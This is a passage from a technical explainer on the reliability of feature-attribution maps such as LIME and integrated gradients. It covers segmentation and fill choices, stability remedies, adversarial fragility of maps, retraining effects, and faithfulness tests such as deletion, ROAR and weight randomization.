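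The number of regions explains much of the difference in stability. Agreement between runs rose with the number of copies under every division, but more slowly on pages with more regions. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.62, below SLIC's. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a division. A single region covering the whole page would give the same ranking every time but would not show which parts of the page mattered. The 4 × 4 grid was the most stable option in the study, but its deletion score was worse than either superpixel method's.

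Even with text boxes, the surrogate left 44% of the variation in the scores unexplained. The paper doesn't state how many runs, images or copies the averages come from, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME revealed a known shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes specific to their class. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier research which found that networks rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions, and that standard LIME did not reveal this. They checked 60 documents themselves. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five for only five of those 15 documents. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71.

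They attribute this to the code's small size, since SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding blank paper. The comparison covers only documents where text boxes had already ranked the code first, so it can't show whether SLIC ever finds a code that text boxes miss. But it does show that an analyst using SLIC on a misclassified invoice could miss the shortcut.

### What replaces a removed part

An attribution compares a part of the input with its replacement. The classifier gives "not good" a score of 0.2. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which scores 0.3, so the effect of "good" is −0.1. If "bad" replaced "good" instead, and "not bad" scored 0.7, the effect would be −0.5, although the classifier and the original text are the same.

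For photos, LIME usually replaces hidden superpixels with a colour. Tan and colleagues compared black, white, red, blue, yellow and the superpixel's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the Jaccard index for the most important superpixel stayed below 0.7, so changing the colour often changed which superpixel ranked first.

Choosing the fill colour more carefully doesn't always help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fills on a photo of a plaster that the network labelled "band-aid". The fills included black, the image's average colour and the average of the neighbouring superpixels. The plaster didn't rank first in any of the eight maps. The outline of a filled superpixel can reveal the object's shape, whatever the colour.

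Flat patches can also mislead the classifier. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran LIME with a grey fill on 200 photos. The classifier labelled about a fifth of the 100,000 masked copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), regardless of what the original photo showed. When nearly every copy scores close to zero for the original class, the surrogate has little to fit, and the map depends mostly on the random masks.

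Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used an inpainting model, a network that fills a gap with plausible scenery. On 1,000 photos, with five runs of 500 copies each, the maps from different runs agreed more closely than they did with grey patches. The advantage was clearest for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but plain LIME was often steadier on birds and medium-sized objects.

Lindl and colleagues later found the opposite. Over ten runs on each of 100 photos, plain LIME had the highest agreement, at 0.889, followed by their own inpainting method at 0.852 and Agarwal and Nguyen's at 0.723. Differences in setup could explain this, since Lindl and colleagues compared inpainting with the package's average-colour fill instead of grey. Realistic copies don't guarantee more stable maps, but they may still be useful, and Lindl and colleagues' method ranked the plaster first.

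Inpainting can restore the object it is meant to remove. In one photo, a few pixels at the edge of a superpixel were enough for the inpainting model to redraw the rose hips. Lindl and colleagues had to enlarge each gap by several pixels to prevent this.

### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is to run more copies, which increases computing time in proportion. S-LIME, a 2021 method by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, sets the number of copies automatically. It tests statistically whether another set of copies would be likely to change the chosen features, and runs more if so. According to Tan and colleagues, this makes LIME much slower. The test covers only chance variation, so it can't detect an unsuitable kernel or fill.

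Visani and co-authors proposed two indices to measure LIME's instability. One measures how often repeated runs select the same features, and the other how often the features' coefficients agree within their margins of error. Having both is useful because LIME can select the same word in every run but give it widely varying coefficients.

DLIME, another version of LIME, replaces the random copies with real training examples, grouped by similarity, so every run gives the same answer. But the nearest group may contain nothing very close to the input, and Tan and colleagues warn that the result may describe the model's local behaviour poorly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes OptiLIME as a search for a kernel width that combines a good fit with stability. Preferring stability can favour a wide kernel, which in the two-word example gives "good" the less useful sign.

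BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, starts with a prior belief about each attribution and updates it using the classifier's scores for the perturbed copies of the input. LIME's ordinary ridge penalty works like a prior that every attribution is close to zero. A stronger prior makes runs agree more, but part of that agreement comes from the prior rather than the classifier.

**GLIME** samples copies close to the original more often instead of giving them more weight. Tan and colleagues' binomial version keeps each part with a probability above ½ and counts all copies equally. With enough copies, it gives the same attributions as LIME with the same kernel. In their experiments, 200 to 400 copies were enough for stable maps at a kernel width where LIME was still unstable with 2,000.

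They also report that the method converges exponentially faster than LIME, but this compares two upper bounds, and LIME's may be very loose. With 1,024 copies, the Jaccard index was 0.998 at a narrow width of 0.25, 0.772 at 0.5 and 0.661 at 5. At 0.25, their formula gives each superpixel about a one in nine million chance of being removed, so almost every run would consist entirely of unaltered photos. If the experiment followed the formula, the near-perfect stability at that width is not evidence about the classifier.

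A second version of GLIME adds random noise to the image instead of removing parts, so it needs no fill colour. Its index at a width of 0.25 rose from 0.872 with 128 copies to 0.911 with 1,024. However, this version measures sensitivity to small disturbances, which is closer to a gradient than to the effect of removing a part.

**LIME-LLM** (January 2026) replaces deleted words with fluent text. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues give a language model a mask and ask it to keep some words exactly and rewrite the others. Half of the 20 rewritten copies should preserve the predicted label, and the other half should change it.

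They tested the method on 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly: film-review sentences (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People had marked the words that justified each label. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random order scores 0.5. PR-AUC depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are marked ones.

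| Texts | Measure | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | ROC-AUC | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SST-2 | PR-AUC | 0.366 | 0.483 | 0.425 |
| HateXplain | ROC-AUC | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| HateXplain | PR-AUC | 0.234 | 0.491 | 0.485 |
| CoLA | ROC-AUC | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |
| CoLA | PR-AUC | 0.210 | 0.402 | 0.457 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but integrated gradients has a higher PR-AUC than LIME-LLM on two of them. These scores measure agreement with people, and a classifier may have used different words from the ones people chose. The test also left out every misclassified text.

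LIME's scores look suspicious, because 0.255 is far worse than a random order would score. One possible cause is that the package explains class 1 by default. In CoLA, class 1 means "acceptable", but the test used only sentences that the classifier had called unacceptable. If so, reversing the signs would raise LIME's score to about 0.745, above LIME-LLM's. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the text explainer's default is 25.

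The choice of language model is another setting that can change LIME-LLM's results. On HateXplain, its ROC-AUC was 0.627 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash. Explaining the 150 texts with Claude took 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each, and used about 2,650 tokens per text.

### A check to run on any LIME map

To separate random variation from the effect of settings, a practitioner can first run LIME with ten different seeds and record the mean and standard deviation of each attribution. For an image, all ten runs should use the same saved segmentation, because quickshift also depends on a random seed and could otherwise change the superpixels between runs.

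The ranking is meaningful only where the gaps between attributions are large compared with the variation between runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) score this in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run a method 50 times, compare the spread of each feature's attributions with the others', and count how many features, starting from the top, remain clearly separate. They tested the score on tabular data, but the calculation also works for superpixels and words.

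Suppose that, in the photo of the tabby labelled "lynx", the ear tufts have an average weight of 0.20, the face 0.12 and the sofa 0.11, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. On Conti and colleagues' scale, where 0 means identical spreads and 1 means no overlap, the ear tufts and the face score about 0.98, while the face and the sofa score only 0.33. The ear tufts clearly rank first, but the face's lead over the sofa is too uncertain to base an explanation on. Running four times as many copies would halve the standard deviations and might separate the face from the sofa.

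The next step is to repeat the runs with a second segmentation, such as SLIC if the first runs used quickshift, or text boxes instead of superpixels for a scanned page. For a text, words can be grouped into phrases, so that "not good" becomes a single part. If the ear tufts no longer rank highly when the boundaries move, the first map partly reflected where those boundaries lay. One more run with a different fill colour and another with a different kernel width cover the remaining settings.

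The last step is to check the surrogate's fit. If R² is near zero, or the surrogate's prediction for the original input is far from the classifier's score, the attributions describe the classifier badly even if all ten seeds agree. A good fit is weaker evidence that the attributions are reliable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested LIME on tabular data and found that R² stayed almost constant while the attributions changed, so checking the fit can't replace the repeated runs.

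## Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Even when every setting is fixed, a map can change while the classifier still predicts "lynx" with the same probability. A barely visible change to the photo, a different encoding of the pixels, or a second round of training can cause this.

### Tiny changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photos that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. They computed maps with integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLift, then raised or lowered each pixel value at random by 8 levels out of 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels.

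This measure is strict, since a thin highlight that shifts by one pixel can lose all its overlap but look the same to a reader. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, but changes of the same size optimised to disturb the maps altered them much more. In one photo, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, although the label remained "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

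Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, included LIME in a similar comparison. For each input, they searched nearby inputs for the largest value of

(change in the attributions) / (change in the input)

All the methods tested on 100 handwritten digits had large ratios, and LIME was affected most. Altering a photo of a bull mastiff so slightly that the network's probability went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 made the plain gradient's map look completely different.

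The paper doesn't mention fixing LIME's random masks, so they may account for much of its poor result. If chance alone changes the attributions by 0.05 between two runs, and the two inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio is already 5. Superpixel boundaries can also move when the pixels change.

LIME's attributions should stay fairly steady under a tiny change to the photo if the original and altered versions use the same masks and superpixels. With a very wide kernel, each attribution is the difference between two average scores, so if the change alters the score of every masked copy by at most 0.01, no attribution can change by more than 0.02. This requires the classifier to be steady on the masked copies as well as on the photo.

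Text has no equivalent of a barely visible change to an image, because swapping even one word changes its embedding in a discrete step. The closest test is to replace a word with a synonym, such as "film" with "movie", confirm that the score is nearly the same, and compare the other words' attributions before and after.

### How a gradient can turn while the score stands still

A function can be almost flat and still have a gradient that changes rapidly. Take

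f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 × sin(100 × (x₁ − x₂))

The last term is a ripple that never changes the score by more than 0.01. But its slope can reach its height times its frequency, 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is as large as the slope of the main terms. The rate at which the slope changes, called *curvature*, can reach the height times the frequency squared, 0.01 × 100² = 100. Curvature determines how fast the gradient turns.

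The table gives attributions for three nearby inputs. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of (0, 0). LIME sets removed features to 0, weights all four copies equally and uses no ridge penalty.

| Input | Score | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.99 and 1.01 |
| (1.008, 0.992) | 2.01 | 1 and 1 | 1.65 and 0.36 | 1.01 and 1.00 |
| (1.016, 0.984) | 2.00 | 0 and 2 | 1.02 and 0.98 | 1.02 and 0.98 |

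Changing each feature by less than 2% completely reverses the gradient but leaves the score at 2. Integrated gradients changes about half as much. LIME hardly changes because it uses only scores, which the ripple barely affects.

Averaging along the path helps when the ripple rises and falls along it. Between (0, 0) and (1.016, 0.984), the ripple's slope goes from +1 to −1, so it averages out. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), however, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the ripple's slope is the same at every point and adding more steps will not remove it.

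Averaging also helps because when the input moves, the point halfway along the path moves only half as far, and the baseline doesn't move. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives a limit on how much a map can change for a single-layer network. In the limit for integrated gradients, the curvature term is multiplied by ½ because of this smaller movement along the path. That term also grows with the distance between input and baseline, and another term depends on the slope. A single layer can't show the whole problem, because its plain gradient is always a multiple of the same list of weights, so the gradient can change in size but not in pattern.

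Maps for images are especially easy to change because images have so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues note that thousands of tiny changes can add up inside the network. Suppose every pixel changes by the same small amount, and a unit's weights are equal in size with squares that add up to 1. The largest combined effect on the unit then grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so an image with 100 times as many pixels allows 10 times the effect. They also found that maps for the smaller CIFAR-10 images changed less than maps for ImageNet photos.

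### Smoothing the map

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how much SmoothGrad's maps can change when the image changes. If the gradient's size never exceeds G and the noise has standard deviation σ, the map changes by at most G/(2σ) times the change in the image. With G = 4, the factor is 20 for σ = 0.1 and 4 for σ = 0.5. The same limit applies to a version of LIME that makes its copies of the image by adding noise.

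In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives both features a gradient of almost exactly 1 at all three inputs. However, the map now describes the model's average behaviour on noisy versions of the photo. Too much noise can average away a real response to fine detail, such as the texture of the cat's fur.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that limits the influence of large gradients. At each step along the path, it divides the change in the score among the features, giving feature i the share

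exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where g is the gradient and τ is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal. The shares add up to 1, so the attributions still satisfy completeness.

Myana and colleagues tested their own method on eleven networks, six with ImageNet photos and five with photos of pets. They made 50 small random changes to each of 100 images and recorded the worst result. Their most informative measure divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image, so a value of 30 means a 1% change in the image goes with a 30% change in the map. The ImageNet results follow, and lower values are better.

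| Network | Integrated gradients | New method | New method with gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 1.1 | 41.6 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 2.2 | 21.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 10.2 |

On the pet photos, the new method was 9 to 21 times steadier than integrated gradients on four networks. On the fifth, a ViT-B, it was less steady, scoring 26.0 against 10.2 for integrated gradients (lower is steadier). The paper's main reported gains, of up to four orders of magnitude, come from measures that don't adjust for the size of the attributions, so a method that produces smaller numbers automatically scores better.

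Even the relative measure favours the new method, because the method's formula gives every feature a share of the credit. If a score equals x₁ and ignores x₂, the gradients are 1 and 0. At the recommended τ of 3, x₁ gets 58% of the credit and x₂ gets 42%, which violates the dummy axiom. The amount common to all features makes relative changes look small. If two attributions swap from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the relative change is 39%. If both start 10 higher, the same swap is a change of only 1.9%, although the ranking still reverses.

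The last column of the table supports this explanation. Myana and colleagues tried a version that multiplies each share by the sign of the feature's gradient, so that positive and negative amounts can cancel. On the first three networks, this version lost most or all of the advantage over integrated gradients. Signs also matter when studying an error, because without them a pixel that lowers the score for "lynx" gets positive credit at every step where that score rises.

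The method did about as well as the best alternative on tests that add or remove the highest-ranked pixels, and each step took about 25% longer than with integrated gradients. It is a reasonable way to rank pixels, but the stability figures don't show that its rankings are many times more stable.

### Shifts that the model cancels out

Two networks can also make identical predictions from differently encoded images. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. Both networks had the same weights and gradients, and gave the same output for every digit.

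To see what happens to the map, suppose a single unit computes 2x and a pixel has the value 0.8, so the output is 1.6. After the shift, the pixel is −0.2 and the unit computes 2x + 2, which is again 1.6.

| Encoding | Pixel | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

In the second encoding, zero means white. The attribution of −0.4 correctly compares the pixel with white, but a reader who expects a comparison with black will misread it. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in the full network. Integrated gradients gave different maps for the two encodings when the baseline was all zeros, but identical maps when the baseline was black, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the data.

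That definition fails if the shift isn't the same for every pixel. When they added a checkered pattern to all the images, it appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried, even though the network had compensated for it. The integrated gradients formula depends only on the gradients and the difference between input and baseline, so the added pattern cancels if the baseline goes through the same transformation as the input. In practice, this means creating the baseline as an ordinary image and running it through the same preprocessing code as the photo.

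LIME needs the same care when it uses a fixed fill colour. If it instead fills each superpixel with its average colour, a constant shift changes the fill by the same amount, so the attributions stay the same as long as the superpixels do.

### Retrained models with different maps

Models with similar accuracy can also have different maps because they learned to use different features. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They trained ten small prediction modules on top of each of six pretrained networks with fixed weights, using different random starts and different splits of 1,367 images. They made maps with LIME and two other methods.

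Maps from the same architecture typically agreed, but maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even where predictions were equally good. For example, the predictions of the networks DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins had correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 with people's ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten maps before comparing architectures, so noise from single training runs doesn't fully explain the weak agreement. However, they retrained only the final modules. Training whole networks from scratch would also change the features those modules receive, which could lower agreement within an architecture.

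Correlated features make such differences likely. Suppose a lynx's ear tufts and its ruff of cheek fur always appear together in the training photos. One model could rely only on the tufts and another only on the ruff, and both would classify every training photo correctly. For a photo with both features, the first model's attributions would be 1 for the tufts and 0 for the ruff, and the second model's would be the reverse.

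Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated in this way, no feature ranking can simultaneously be faithful to every model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. This is because if one good model relies more on the tufts and another more on the ruff, any single ranking of the two contradicts one of the models. For a perfectly symmetrical pair, retraining reverses the order half the time.

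The measurements cover feature rankings for whole datasets, made mainly with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The core argument doesn't depend on SHAP, so it also applies to integrated gradients and LIME wherever equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are usually strongly correlated, which is a good reason not to assume that the data determined their exact ranking.

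Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models, so that interchangeable features come out tied. They also suggest a quick test, using five or more models, of whether the order of two features is resolved. The test takes the difference between the two features' attributions in each model and divides the mean difference by its standard error. If five models give differences of 0.05, −0.03, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, the mean is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.016. The ratio is 0.6, far below their threshold of 1.96, so the order is unresolved.

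An average over 25 models doesn't explain an error that one of them made. If the model in use relied on the tufts, a map that highlights the tufts is right for that model, even if a retrained model would rely on the ruff. Retraining matters for a broader claim, for instance that networks trained on these photos identify a lynx by its tufts.

### When the model's reasons really change

Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about tiny changes to the input. If the network's score responds differently to very small changes in two nearly identical images, their gradient maps can differ and both be correct, and the fragility comes from the network.

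Whether such a map is useful depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including background noise that affects only this image. But someone who wants to learn about the subject of the photos needs the features that the model uses consistently, and should expect the explanation to be at least as steady as the model.

Making a large change to both versions of the input can distinguish a real change in what the model relies on from a ripple. In the ripple example, setting either feature to 0 lowers the score by about 1 at both (1, 1) and (1.016, 0.984). The model relies on both features equally at both points, and the reversed gradient reflects only the effect of tiny changes.

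Another model returns x₁ when a third feature, x₃, is above 0.5 and returns x₂ otherwise. Its score is 1 at both (1, 1, 0.51) and (1, 1, 0.49). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 0 at the first input but has no effect at the second, so the score really does depend on different features at the two inputs.

This switch barely changes the integrated gradients attributions. On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0.51), x₃ stays below 0.5 for the first 98%. The attributions are therefore 0.02 for x₁ and 0.98 for x₂, compared with 0 and 1 at the second input. The map is very stable, but at the first input it assigns most of the attribution to the wrong feature.

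One way to check the map for the tabby labelled "lynx" is to make ten copies of the photo with faint noise added, confirm that the score barely changes, and compute a map for each copy. LIME should use the same masks and superpixels for every copy, and integrated gradients should use the same baseline. It is better to compare total attributions for whole regions, such as the ears and the sofa, than to compare single pixels, because pixel order is the least stable part of a map. If the region with the highest total differs between two copies, greying out each candidate region in both shows whether the classifier's response to that region changed too.

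### Training for steadier maps

Training can also reduce the model's curvature. The usual approach is *adversarial training*, which looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's loss (its measure of error), then trains the model on the altered image. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty based on integrated gradients, which attribute the change in loss to the pixels, using the original image as the baseline and the altered one as the input.

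By completeness, these attributions add up to the total change in the loss, which adversarial training already keeps small. But large positive and negative attributions can cancel to give a small total, so Chen and colleagues penalise the sum of absolute values. They tested the trained models with the optimised changes of Ghorbani and colleagues. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed at the top (the top 1,000 for flowers and the top 100 for the rest).

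| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2%, 47% | 98.4%, 63% | 98.3%, 72% |
| Clothing | 90.9%, 39% | 85.7%, 46% | 85.4%, 72% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6%, 54% | 97.6%, 69% | 95.7%, 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8%, 8% | 83.8%, 56% | 82.4%, 66% |

The penalty made maps steadier on all four datasets but lowered accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The comparison covers only correctly classified images, so it doesn't show how steady the maps are for misclassified ones. Chen and colleagues concede that a steady attribution isn't necessarily correct. Someone can even deliberately build a model whose maps mislead.

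The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when noise was added to the image. But a second measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better), got worse on all three datasets. For integrated gradients, it rose from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.26 to 9.19 on clothing images. Part of this rise could come from the logits changing less after adversarial training. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training lowered the figures to 4.36 and 8.56, still above those for ordinary training.

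None of this training helps explain an error a model has already made. Retraining produces a different model, which may label the tabby correctly or call it a lynx for another reason.

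## Testing whether a map describes the model

A stable map can still be wrong about the model. A program that marks the edges in a photo produces the same map for every network, so the map contains no information about any of them. It often looks sensible anyway, because people expect a cat detector to rely on the cat's outline.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its *plausibility*, which is whether it makes sense to people. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Judging maps by whether they highlight the right object can also penalise faithful ones. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them. A map that correctly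 highlights the road would fail a test based on the car's outline.

Testing faithfulness directly is difficult because there is usually no correct answer to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody would need a map if they already knew what the model relied on. The usual tests change the input, the model or the training data, and check whether the map or the score responds as it should.

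### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests that DiffID combines. Each test plots the classifier's score against the share of pixels removed or inserted and measures the area under the curve. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose the tabby photo has four equal regions and the lynx probability starts at 0.8. Map A ranks the ear tufts first, then the face, body and sofa. Map B ranks them in the opposite order.

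| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Map A does better. The test also works when the label is wrong, because it measures what supports the score for "lynx", whether or not the animal is a lynx.

The main objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues also raised, is that the score may fall only because a photo with holes in it looks strange. The holes can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photo on a plain background can lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they start the insertion test from a blurred copy to avoid sharp edges around the inserted regions. For deletion they fill regions with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify the content of a small blurred region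 from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its first steps stay close to the original photo, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from it.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran both tests on LIME and integrated gradients.

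| Images | Test | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Insertion | 0.807 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | Deletion | 0.388 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertion | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deletion | 0.221 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.051 | 0.029 |

Integrated gradients did better than LIME on both the insertion and deletion tests for the small images. On ImageNet, LIME did better on insertion but not on deletion. The insertion scores varied by about 0.25 between ImageNet photos, far more than the 0.07 difference between the two methods' averages, so the averages are a poor guide to which map is better for a particular photo.

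### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to meet the objection about unnatural images by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

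The new network was trained on images with grey patches, so the patches alone shouldn't lower its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels probably contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

In a control experiment, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

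Another test used a simple artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put the informative features last. When features were removed in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

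On three image datasets, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Squaring the gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image and then averaging them did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which skips the squaring, did worse than a single map. LIME was not among the 18 methods tested. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that integrated gradients did poorly on CIFAR-10, where a retrained network kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed.

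These results are weaker evidence against integrated gradients than they seem, partly because ROAR tests newly trained networks. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR mainly measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a network recognises a lynx only by its ear tufts, and the map correctly highlights them. If the cheek ruff is just as informative, a network retrained without the tufts will learn to use the ruff. Its accuracy won't fall, so the map will get a bad score even though it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden fall in accuracy can reveal it.

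The test also favours smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR result to the level of the best methods, although the underlying attributions were the same. This is probably because the test removes whole patches when a map is smooth, but scattered pixels when it is speckled, and a network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours. Integrated gradients is therefore at a disadvantage, because it produces speckled maps.

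ROAR is also impractical for someone trying to explain a single wrong prediction. It requires a map for every training image and many rounds of training, and it gives one average for the whole dataset.

### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) tested maps by changing the model instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting at the output, and recomputed the map after each layer. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned.

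Some maps barely changed, most clearly those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive values at each ReLU. Its maps still showed the object's outline after the upper layers' weights were randomized, whereas the plain gradient's maps changed.

The integrated gradients maps changed clearly when drawn with signed values, but still resembled the photo when drawn with absolute values. They resembled it because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline of 0, the average gradient is multiplied by 0.9 for a bright pixel of 0.9 and by 0.1 for a dark pixel of 0.1.

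| | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 |
| Average gradient, random network | −1.5 | 2 |
| Attribution, trained network | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Attribution, random network | −1.35 | 0.2 |

Randomization reverses both signs, so a signed map changes completely. A map of absolute values would look almost the same for both networks, because the bright pixel dominates in each. This is another reason to keep the signs when drawing a map.

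Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is small for a nearly linear model. They argue that such methods could therefore also tend to behave like edge detectors. However, their bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, so it may allow a large remainder for an image with 30,000 values.

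Later papers dispute how much the randomization test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the results. If the object is the only thing in the picture that any network could respond to, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Similar maps then don't show that the method ignores the model. On tasks they designed themselves, some of the original conclusions no longer held.

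Binder and co-authors (2023) found two further problems. Randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers intact at first, and parts of the network that were strongly active are likely to keep a strong influence on the output, so a faithful map should change only partly. Uninformative, noisy maps can also easily get high scores, because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other.

The test is therefore better for spotting suspect methods than for ranking them. LIME should pass almost automatically, since it uses only the classifier's scores, and randomizing the weights changes those scores. But passing doesn't show that LIME's surrogate fits the classifier well.

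### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also plant a feature and train a model to use it, so they know which inputs a map should highlight. Bastings and co-authors (2021) did this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They inserted special tokens into some of the training texts and made those tokens determine the label. After checking that the trained model used the shortcut, they counted how often each method ranked the planted tokens at the top.

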